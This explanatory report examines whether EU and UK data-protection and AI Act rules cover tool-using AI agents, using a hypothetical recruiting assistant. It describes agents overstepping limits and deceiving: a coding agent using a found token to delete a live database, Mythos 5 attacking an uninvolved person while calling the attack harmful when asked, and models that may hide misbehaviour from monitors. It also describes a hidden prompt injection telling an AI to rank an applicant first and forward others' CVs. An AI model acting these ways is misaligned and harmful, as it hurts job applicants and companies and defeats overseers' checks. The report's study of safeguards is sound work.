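# Do data-protection and output-safety rules cover AI agents that act through tools over many steps?

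## How an AI agent acts, and what it means for a rule to cover it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and calling tools, with little human approval in between. A tool here is any outside software the system can operate, such as a search engine, a mailbox, a company database or a payment service. Companies already use agents to write and test code, answer customers and process refunds. Software firms also promote them as personal assistants that can make bookings, buy things and write letters for their users.

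Most of the law that might govern agents predates their widespread use. Lawmakers wrote most AI rules for systems that produce an output, such as a paragraph or a credit score, for a person to read and use. They wrote most privacy rules for organisations that know in advance which personal data they will use, why, and with whom they will share it. An agent may determine these things partway through a task. Regulators and scholars disagree about whether the existing rules cover agents, partly because they mean different things by "cover".

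### The loop

A modern agent is built around a large language model. On its own, the model can do little more than take in and produce text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to databases, memory, operating systems and other software. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, calls a model with these connections "scaffolded" in its *Tech Futures* report on agentic AI.

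The agent then works in a loop. A person gives it a goal, often in one sentence. The model drafts a plan by breaking the goal into smaller tasks, and picks one to start with. It then writes a tool call, a short request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result, such as a web page, a list of files or an error message, to the text the model works from. The model uses the result to revise its plan and write the next call, and repeats this until it finishes, gives up or asks someone for help.

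Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, point out that this loop combines probabilistic and deterministic steps. The model chooses the next action probabilistically, so the same instruction can lead to different calls. Execution is generally deterministic, meaning that the software does what the call specifies. Nobody can therefore list in advance everything an agent will do, but whoever controls the software between the model and the tools can, in principle, see each call before it runs and refuse it.

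An AI agent can act through tools, whereas a chatbot without tools only produces words, which have no effect until a person acts on them, however long the conversation. The ICO's report therefore excludes chatbots with no link to external tools, even if their sellers call them agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also treats tool use as the critical difference and adds four other traits: planning, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changing things outside the system, and adjusting to results. The boundary is blurry. A chatbot that runs a web search before it answers has called a tool but changed nothing in the world, and some agents stop for confirmation before every action. Hacker and Holweg describe a range from a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, to a human "on the loop", who only supervises the whole.

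Agents can also go wrong through the combined effect of many actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted stock competently, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the machine lost money. A later version, at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A reviewer who read Claude's messages one at a time might have found little to object to in most of them.

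### Clearing the hiring inbox

In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized company in the EU uses a general office assistant. A software vendor sells the assistant, which runs on a model from a separate AI developer. A recruiter types "clear the hiring inbox" and turns to other work. The assistant then takes six steps.

1. It takes the instruction and draws up a plan: sort the applications, invite the best candidates, reject the rest.
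2. It reads 200 emails and the CVs attached to them. One email contains a line of white text on a white background, which tells any AI system to rank this applicant first and to forward the other CVs to an outside address.
3. It searches the web for each candidate and reads what comes up, including professional profiles, an old news story and a photograph from a political rally.
4. It sends the candidates' details to an outside scoring service, which returns a number for each.
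5. It saves notes on the candidates to its memory, for use in later tasks.
6. It sends 20 invitations and 180 rejections from the recruiter's account.

Most of this example is realistic. Nannini and colleagues list recruitment among the most common uses of agents, with systems that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejections. The assistant, not the recruiter, chose steps 3, 4 and 5 (the web search, the scoring service and the stored notes) as sensible ways to carry out a vague instruction.

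The hidden line in step 2 is a prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the recruiter's request and the applicant's email as one run of text, with no reliable sign of which words it should obey. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* cites a real prompt injection incident on Google's Antigravity platform. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, and their paper, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, lists the limited defences against prompt injection in agents among the field's significant gaps.

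### What surrounds the model

The damage the hidden line can do depends largely on the execution environment, which is everything around the model that determines what its tool calls can reach. The parts of this environment are easiest to see in the hiring case.

| Part | What it settles | In the hiring inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Which tools exist and how calls run | Mail program, web browser, link to the scoring service |
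| Accounts | In whose name the agent acts | The recruiter's own login |
| Permissions | What the agent may read, change or send | The whole mailbox, and mail to any address |
| Network access | Which outside computers the agent can contact | The open web |
| Memory | What carries over to later tasks | Notes on every candidate |
| Logs | What someone can reconstruct afterwards | A folder of sent mail, and perhaps a record of tool calls |

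*Beyond Task Success* (2026), a framework for evaluating and governing agents, adds approvals, which are points where the software waits for a person. The hiring assistant has no approval points.

The principle of least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. If the company had followed it and let the assistant write only to addresses that applications had come from, the assistant could not have forwarded 199 CVs to a new address, but it could still have ranked the dishonest applicant first. *Beyond Task Success* states that controls of this sort can enforce only requirements that software can judge from the information it has while the agent runs. An unfair ranking is harder for software to recognise than an unfamiliar address.

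An agent can cause harm without an attacker. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login credentials. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that worked with the company's cloud provider, and with this token it deleted the storage volume that held the live database. A token that could not delete the volume would have prevented the loss, whereas a check on the wording of the agent's messages would have been of little use.

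The ICO finds that an agent's design and architecture affect how data-protection law applies to it, so choices about which data and tools a system can access "really matter".

### Two families of rules and the people they bind

Output-safety rules concern what an AI system may generate or how companies must label its content. Their usual technical counterpart is the content filter, which checks the text going into or out of a model.

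Data-protection rules govern the use of information about identifiable people. The main such law in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation needs a specific purpose for using such data, may use no more than that purpose requires, and must keep the data secure. The ICO is concerned that organisations may define purposes too broadly to accommodate open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more information than their instructions call for. Agents may also infer sensitive facts that nobody asked for, as the hiring assistant might from the photograph in step 3.

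Each family of rules defines its own responsible parties. Under the EU AI Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. In the hiring case, the vendor is the provider of the assistant, the AI developer is the provider of the underlying model, and the employer is the deployer.

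Data-protection law classifies the same people differently. The controller decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The employer is almost certainly a controller. The vendor and the scoring service might be processors, or controllers for some purposes, and parties often dispute which.

Some participants have no role under the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues note that third parties often build and maintain the tools an agent relies on, and that the Act treats these suppliers as neither model providers nor system providers. A scoring service that runs its own AI would be a provider of that AI, but the company that supplies the mail connector would probably have no role.

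### Scope, duty and enforcement

To ask whether a rule covers an agent is to ask three things.

- Scope: does the law apply to the agent, and to the person whose conduct matters?
- Duty: does the law require something that addresses the risk?
- Enforcement: can people comply, can someone check that they have, and can an authority compel them if they have not?

The AI Act has no legal category called "agent", but it defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, including decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Nannini and colleagues find that an agent satisfies every element of this definition, and Gardhouse and colleagues agree for most agents. A system can fall within an Act without falling under a particular duty, so it makes sense to test scope one duty at a time. Most of the AI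 Act's substantive obligations attach only to high-risk systems, those in one of its listed uses or regulated products. A system's class depends in part on its intended purpose, the use for which the provider says it is meant, so a general office assistant is hard to classify.

A rule can pass on scope and still fail to address the risk. One example is a rule that AI-written messages must carry a label. The AI Act's transparency article contains duties of roughly this kind, and Nannini and colleagues list it among the rules that apply to agents sending sales messages. If the labelling rule also covers the rejection emails in step 6, it passes on scope. Enforcement also looks easy, since an inspector only has to open an email and look for the label. But the rule fails on duty. A candidate whose CV the scoring service confused with someone else's learns that a machine wrote the rejection, but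 is still rejected. The label also doesn't help the people whose CVs went to a stranger.

How well a rule fits a case is often a matter of degree. The AI Act's cybersecurity requirements come much closer to covering the forwarded CVs, but Tech Policy Press objects that they list attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples without naming prompt injection. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. A regulator could plausibly count a hidden line in an email as one, but could also decide not to.

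Enforcement can fail even when a rule clearly applies. The GDPR's security requirement covers the forwarded CVs, but someone has to notice the leak and then work out which of 200 emails caused it. The vendor may hold the log of tool calls, while the employer has only its sent mail. The ICO expects that explaining an agent's actions may take "an intensive investigation of logs and error conditions". The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on a causal link to the system. Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar difficulty in establishing that link, because the harm may come from the model, the tools and the settings acting together. Authorities also need staff to do this work. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, reportedly had 125 staff across all its units in late 2025.

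### Where opinion divides

Some hold that existing law is enough, or nearly enough. In October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) set out how current legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. The DRCF is the forum through which the UK's competition, finance, data protection and communications regulators cooperate. That same month, a director at the ICO, the data protection regulator, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". But the ICO also opened a call for evidence on agents and acknowledged that the way developers train the underlying models poses technical challenges for compliance, as *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) notes. Desai and Riedl (2026) are sceptical of new rules for another reason. They would look to software engineering to solve the problems that agents raise, instead of imposing rules for humans on software.

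Others accept that the law applies and want detail specific to agents. Hacker and Holweg would regulate agents as AI systems with distinct obligations, and shift oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. The Spanish data-protection authority has issued guidance on agents. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) concludes from it that adding an agent to a process will often change the data processing itself, so an organisation must assess its compliance afresh. Nannini and colleagues also take this position, and conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements.

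The most critical position is that the law regulates the wrong unit. Gardhouse and colleagues see a problem of "regulatory fit", not scope. The AI Act attaches duties to a model or a system, assessed largely before it reaches the market, while an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it receives afterwards. Kolt (2026) doubts that ordinary monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Gardhouse and colleagues propose a less radical remedy than their diagnosis suggests. They want regulators to consider the environments in which agents operate and the contract, tort and financial law that already governs those environments, so they partly agree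 with the first camp.

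## Rules on what AI systems say, and whether they reach what agents do

Output-safety rules name a kind of content that an AI system must not produce, or a fact that people should know, such as that they are talking to a machine, and make a company responsible. The company then trains its model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, or attaches a label. Anyone can check the result by looking at the output. This approach suits harms that lie in the content itself, such as a fake nude photograph, which injures its subject as soon as someone makes it. But whether an email with a CV attached is harmful depends on who receives it.

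### Labels and bans

The AI Act's disclosure and labelling duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main ones: chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, deepfakes must be labelled, and AI-generated content must carry a mark that software can detect. Providers of generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the marks. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for omitting them as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

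In the hiring inbox, these duties apply only where the assistant deals with people. A candidate who exchanges messages with the assistant is dealing with an AI system, so the vendor probably has to design the assistant to tell them that. No person reads the web searches, the request to the scoring service or the notes saved to memory, so there is nobody to inform about those steps.

The EU's newest output rule is much stricter. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, bans "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

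A provider can break the ban by selling a system intended for such material, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produces it. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, list refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider must respond if it learns that users have bypassed them. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material intentionally, so accidental generation does not count.

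So even this rule goes beyond filtering, since the provider has to deal with misuse after the sale. But it is still defined by one kind of content, so an inspector can test the system by requesting a forbidden image and seeing whether it produces one. In the hiring case there is no forbidden text to test for, because the assistant could forward 199 CVs to a stranger with a polite message.

An agent can also request content that another system generates. Suppose a user asks an office assistant for a banned image, and the assistant sends the request to an outside image service, which generates the picture. The ban clearly applies to the service's provider. Whether it also applies to the assistant's vendor is arguable and probably depends on whether an authority treats the assistant and its tools as one system.

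It is too early to judge enforcement. One day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

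### From one reply to a whole conversation

Rules for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, already cover more than individual replies. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours of a continuing conversation, whatever the messages contain, that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

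The Cyberspace Administration of China went further in December 2025, when it published draft measures on human-like interactive services. The draft covers AI services that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Providers would have to watch for signs of extreme emotion or dependence and intervene, prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user talks of suicide.

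Lawmakers can therefore attach duties to a whole course of interaction, requiring a system to track time, keep some record of earlier exchanges, and bring in a person. That design would suit agents rather well. For example, a rule could require a pause after an agent has sent fifty emails, or a human check before it sends personal data to a service it has never used. But the California law and the Chinese draft address the user's emotional state, not the effects of the system's actions on other people. SB 243 also excludes bots used only for customer service, a business's operations or productivity, and this exclusion covers most office agents, including the hiring assistant.

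### What a check on each output misses

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, separate the risks of a model generating text from the risks of it acting. One difference is that an agent's actions can add up to harm even when each step looks fine. In the hiring case, looking up a candidate and saving a note are both ordinary, but after two hundred of each, the employer may hold a file on the political views of everyone who applied.

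Li and colleagues cite AgentLeak, a benchmark with 1,000 scenarios in which several agents work together in fields such as healthcare and finance. Audits that looked only at outputs missed 41.7% of the privacy violations, since agents also leaked data in their messages to each other. Such audits could miss a smaller share for a single assistant, which has no other agents to message but still passes data to its tools.

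Whether a step does harm can also depend on what the agent can reach. A filter reading the command that deleted PocketOS's live database would have needed information about what the access token could do, but the command didn't include it. François and colleagues similarly describe safety as at least as much a property of the system as of the model.

Content filters usually check the user's prompt and the assistant's final reply, but a prompt injection enters between the two. The recruiter's instruction was harmless, and the assistant's closing message that it had cleared the inbox would be too. Agents can also behave unsafely when no instruction is harmful, and a duty to refuse harmful requests does not cover those cases. Li and colleagues report that on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 356 tasks with real tools such as a web browser and a command line, agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86%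 of the tasks where safety was at stake, even with benign prompts.

A provider can withhold a chatbot's reply, but nobody can recall the 180 rejections once the agent has sent them. A check on an agent therefore has to run between the tool call and its execution, because a later check can only record what went wrong.

During long tasks, the text a model works from can grow too long, so the surrounding software condenses it into a summary that may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues point to real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions, but they found no benchmark that tests for this failure.

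### Models that talk safely and act unsafely

Experiments from 2026 suggest that models often can't be relied on to avoid doing the harmful things they refuse to describe, which makes these gaps matter more.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, compared the same model as a chatbot and as an agent. They took 400 harmful requests from an existing dataset and wrote a harmless counterpart for each. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, received the requests either alone or with what an agent normally gets: a role description, instructions for using tools, and a list of available tools. It refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

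The researchers then looked for the cause inside the model. Earlier work had found that a model's internal activity shifts in a particular direction when it is about to refuse, so they measured how well that direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Llama scored 0.927 as a chatbot. Adding the role description barely changed the score, and the instructions lowered it slightly, but the tool list brought it down to 0.740. Small models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed the same pattern, and padding the chatbot's prompt to the same length had only a slight effect.

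The format of the tool list mattered more than its content. Developers usually describe tools in JSON, a structured data format. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the list as plain text, Llama's score recovered to 0.885. When they kept the JSON and replaced the descriptions with nonsense words, it reached only 0.776. They suspect that training teaches models to treat the format as a cue to act.

If this holds more widely, a provider could train its model to refuse harmful requests, pass every chat test, and still sell an agent that rarely refuses them. The size of the drop is less certain, because the 58% and 3% come from one small model released in 2024. On a different test, the more recent GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash each refused only about 40% of harmful requests when working as agents.

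Safety tests that run models as agents give conflicting results. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four benchmarks. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant malicious instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench puts the agent under pressure to meet a target and records whether it breaks ethical or legal limits to do so. The table gives the rate of unsafe results for four of the models.

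| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured the overall agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). They found a W of 0.10, no more agreement than random rankings would produce.

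Some of this disagreement is expected, since the benchmarks test different risks and some use only 50 cases per model. InjecAgent could also hardly rank the models, because almost every one scored zero. The disagreement between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is odder, because both test planted instructions. GPT-5.4 followed them every time in AgentDojo and never in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues explain the AgentDojo scores by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, but this doesn't explain the InjecAgent scores. If a law required "adequate" safeguards against prompt injection, as the nudification ban does against intimate images, a regulator could pass or fail the same model depending on which benchmark it chose.

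The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared what models say about an action with whether they take it. The study followed a July 2026 incident, one of several that year in laboratory testing. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a software maintainer who was not involved in the test. The incident caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation with seven models. They varied how much evidence each model had that the target was a real, uninvolved person, then either let it continue the task or asked it directly about the situation.

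Given enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but when left to continue, it attacked just as often as before. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where, asked separately, they said an attack would cause harm. This result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models. The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. The share of runs in which a model tried to attack an outsider ranged from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

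These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because every scenario was a cybersecurity challenge and the researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such safeguards were also off in the original test. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had really improved. Still, asking these models questions would have given a regulator the wrong impression of most of them.

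### Output controls that carry over

Output controls still have some use for agents. A tool call is text, so a filter can read it before any software runs it. A plainly harmful request is also no harder to recognise when someone types it to an agent.

The best evidence for this reply also comes from Pan and colleagues, who built a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before any tool runs, SafeKeep shows the agent's model the tool list in plain text and asks it a separate yes-or-no question about whether carrying out the request would be unsafe. If the model answers yes, the software blocks the tools and the model writes a refusal. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%, and the success rate of prompt injections fell from 25.6% to 2.5%. The share of harmful and harmless requests that the agents handled correctly also rose, from 60.9% to 79.6%, so they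 weren't simply refusing more of everything.

The format of the tool list matters a good deal. When the list was left in JSON, the same question raised refusals to only 45.0% and let through about a fifth of the injections. Even the better version allowed nearly three in ten harmful requests, even though the benchmark's requests were fairly blatant.

The AISI study gives this approach some support. Models that went on to attack could often recognise the harm when someone asked them about it outside the task, which is roughly what SafeKeep does. But their answers depended on the facts they had. Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that its target was simulated, and it needed about four added pieces of evidence before it called the attack harmful more often than not. A checker that relies on the agent's account of events can also repeat the agent's mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues cite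 Anthropic's finding that its own monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in another incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

Checks seem to work best where someone has already written down exactly what is allowed. Li and colleagues cite GuardAgent, an agent that vets another agent's actions and was over 98% accurate at applying access rules in healthcare scenarios. Safety advice in the prompt cut unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10% in several benchmarks. A hospital can state precisely who may open which record, so a filter that enforces those rules works much like a limit on permissions. An employer would find it harder to write a rule that stops an assistant from learning too much about a candidate.

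Most of this evidence comes from artificial settings. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 34 ran in sandboxes and only one in a live environment, and 24 measured safety without measuring whether the agent could still do its job. François and colleagues note that most closed models already have some built-in safety mechanisms, such as input and output filters. Vendors could often extend these, but the output rules give them little legal reason to do so. The nudification ban makes refusal training and filtering part of a legal duty, but only for the material it prohibits. Neither Article 50 nor SB 243 requires anyone to read a tool call before it runs, so any such duty would have to come from the AI Act's other rules or from a different body of law.

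## Which AI Act duties attach to an agent, and to whom

The AI Act assigns most duties according to what an AI system is for. Which duties apply to a particular agent depends on whether it is an AI system, whether it does anything the Act prohibits, whether its use is high-risk, whether it interacts with people or generates content, and whether separate duties apply to the model inside it. For most agents, only the high-risk question is hard to answer, and it matters most because it determines whether the Act's requirements on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity apply.

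### No separate category for agents

Nannini and colleagues call the lack of a category for agents a deliberate choice. The drafters defined an AI system by its functions so that they would not have to amend the law whenever AI designs changed. That explains why they left out particular designs, but they can hardly have had today's agents in mind, because the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, well before companies widely used such agents.

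The definition fits agents anyway. It covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so it applies whether or not the hiring assistant asks before sending each email. It also allows for systems that adapt after deployment, as the assistant does when it saves notes for later tasks.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the AI Act's definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, thinks the Act covers agents mainly because they have elements of general-purpose AI systems, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the existing definitions of an AI system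 and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents and that the rules for both apply, but it describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

The Commission's answer is convincing for agents built on language models, because a tool call is one of the model's outputs and running it changes a virtual environment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but a vendor would be unwise to count on escaping the Act this way.

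### The prohibitions

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, which apply regardless of a system's risk class. The Commission considers two of them, harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, particularly relevant to agents. Developers may need to build in safeguards against both. This emphasis makes sense because an agent that sells or negotiates can keep trying different approaches on the same person until one works.

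The hiring assistant comes closest to breaching a different ban, on using biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics, such as political opinions. The ban probably doesn't apply if the assistant infers a candidate's politics from the banners in a photograph of a rally, because biometric categorisation uses a person's face or body. That would leave the inference to data-protection law.

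### When hiring work is high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment, as some medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas from biometrics to the courts. Point 4(a) of the annex covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

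We can therefore infer little about an agent's duties from its technical design. Nannini and colleagues make this point with a table that links what each of nine kinds of agent does to the laws it triggers. Three of them follow in simplified form. The Digital Services Act governs online platforms, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products.

| Kind of agent | What it does | Laws it triggers |
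|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews, drafts rejections | AI Act: high-risk. GDPR, including its rule on automated decisions |
| Customer service | Looks up orders, answers queries, processes refunds | AI Act: transparency duties, and high-risk if it is part of credit or insurance decisions. GDPR. Digital Services Act, if on a platform |
| Personal assistant | Drafts and sorts email, books meetings and travel, summarises documents | AI Act: transparency duties. GDPR. Cyber Resilience Act, for smart-home assistants |

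The other six are agents for coding, finance, sales, research, IT operations and healthcare. Most agents across the nine kinds share the same basic design. The hiring assistant belongs in two rows because its vendor sells it as a general assistant and it does the work of a recruitment agent.

In May 2026, a month after this table appeared, the European Commission published much more detailed guidance. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include examples of recruitment tools that closely match the hiring assistant's steps.

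| What the assistant does | Closest example in the draft | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Organises the CVs | A tool that arranges CV information in a searchable database | No, exempt |
| Ranks the applicants | A matching tool that scores and ranks candidates | Yes |
| Looks up each candidate online | A background-check tool that returns risk scores or alerts | Yes |
| Uses the scoring service | A tool that scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview | Yes |
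| Arranges interviews | A scheduling tool | No, exempt |

The exemptions in Article 6(3) cover tools with a listed use that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. But no system qualifies if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or likely performance. The European Commission considers that the background-check tool does this.

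Under the draft, the Commission would treat linked systems, explicitly including agentic ones, as one system if together they influence a decision about a person in a high-risk use. A vendor therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk class by having one agent file CVs, another search the web and a third book interviews. A procedural component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed the decision. Having a recruiter sign off every rejection doesn't take the system out of the high-risk class either, because human oversight is one of the requirements for systems in that class.

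This largely answers the question for a product sold for recruitment. The same reasoning might help with the office assistant that passes a request for a banned image to an outside service, but the draft covers only high-risk classification.

### A general assistant that ends up hiring

An assistant not sold for recruitment is harder to classify, because its class then depends on how the provider describes its intended purpose in instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

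If the vendor advertises one assistant for all office work and mentions no limits, the Commission's draft would treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where the assistant's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. The vendor would then be the provider of a high-risk system. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not change this if the advertisements showed the assistant sorting applicants.

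If the vendor clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials but the recruiter uses the assistant for it anyway, the assistant is not high-risk as sold. The Act calls this use "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if the provider could have expected it. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse, but the possibility of misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk.

Nannini and colleagues give foreseeable uses more weight than the draft does. They suggest that a vendor that can't predict its customers' uses should either exclude the sensitive ones, both by contract and by technical limits, or design for the strictest duties it can foresee. The draft's passage on general-purpose systems calls for a clear, concrete and consistent description of the system's limits, but not for a technical block. A vendor could therefore meet it through documentation alone, even if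 its assistant still ranked applicants for any user who asked.

Article 25 addresses this gap by moving duties to whoever changes the use. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name or trademark on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer could do any of these almost by accident. It might buy a recruitment assistant and put its own name on it. It might connect a scoring service that the vendor never assessed, which could count as a substantial modification. It might also change a system's intended purpose, as the recruiter did.

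It is unclear whether the recruiter's instruction changed the assistant's intended purpose. If it didn't, nobody has the high-risk duties even though an AI system is ranking applicants, and job seekers' protection depends on how the vendor described the product in its marketing. That is a good reason to think the employer became a provider. But the Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, so an employee who ignores the provider's instructions has arguably misused the product without changing its purpose.

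Making the employer a provider would also be harsh, because the employer would have to document and assess software that it did not write and probably can't inspect. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, but the employer would not be entitled to that help if the original provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

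Article 25 is harder to apply when an agent takes on a task that nobody mentioned. The recruiter mentioned hiring, but if the instruction had been "deal with my email", the assistant might have found the applications and started ranking them on its own initiative. Article 25 applies to a person or company that changes a system's purpose, and it would be hard to identify one here. One could argue that the employer's choice to give the assistant the whole mailbox should count as changing the purpose, but then the legal test would depend on permissions, which the Act's definition of intended purpose doesn't mention.

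The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reported that guidance on substantial modification was also in preparation. Until both are published, employers can probably protect themselves most easily by not giving a general assistant access to the hiring mailbox.

The classification guidelines will not be binding even in their final form. But the law firm Jones Day expects them to become a benchmark for market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that supervise how providers classify their systems (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

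### Duties that apply in any case

If the assistant is not classed as high-risk, the vendor still has the disclosure and marking duties in Article 50. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them, so the developer of the underlying model must provide technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties, and the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designating such models.

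One company may be responsible for both the model and the system, but a vendor doesn't become a model provider by connecting someone else's model to tools. Nannini and colleagues cite Commission guidelines, also non-binding, on companies that fine-tune a model, which means training it further for their own purposes. Such a company takes on a model provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Connecting a model to every mailbox in a company involves no training, yet it may change the harm the model can do far more than fine-tuning would.

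### Four parties with different information

Whoever has a duty also needs the information to carry it out. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers.

In the hiring case, the AI developer knows how it trained and tested the model. It may not know that a vendor has connected the model to a mailbox and a scoring service, so it can't test that combination.

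The vendor knows which tools it has connected. It is also supposed to obtain the developer's technical documentation and, if the assistant is high-risk, to account for the model's known limitations in its risk management. But documentation written for thousands of customers is unlikely to include how often the model follows an instruction hidden in a CV. The vendor also may not know which permissions each employer grants.

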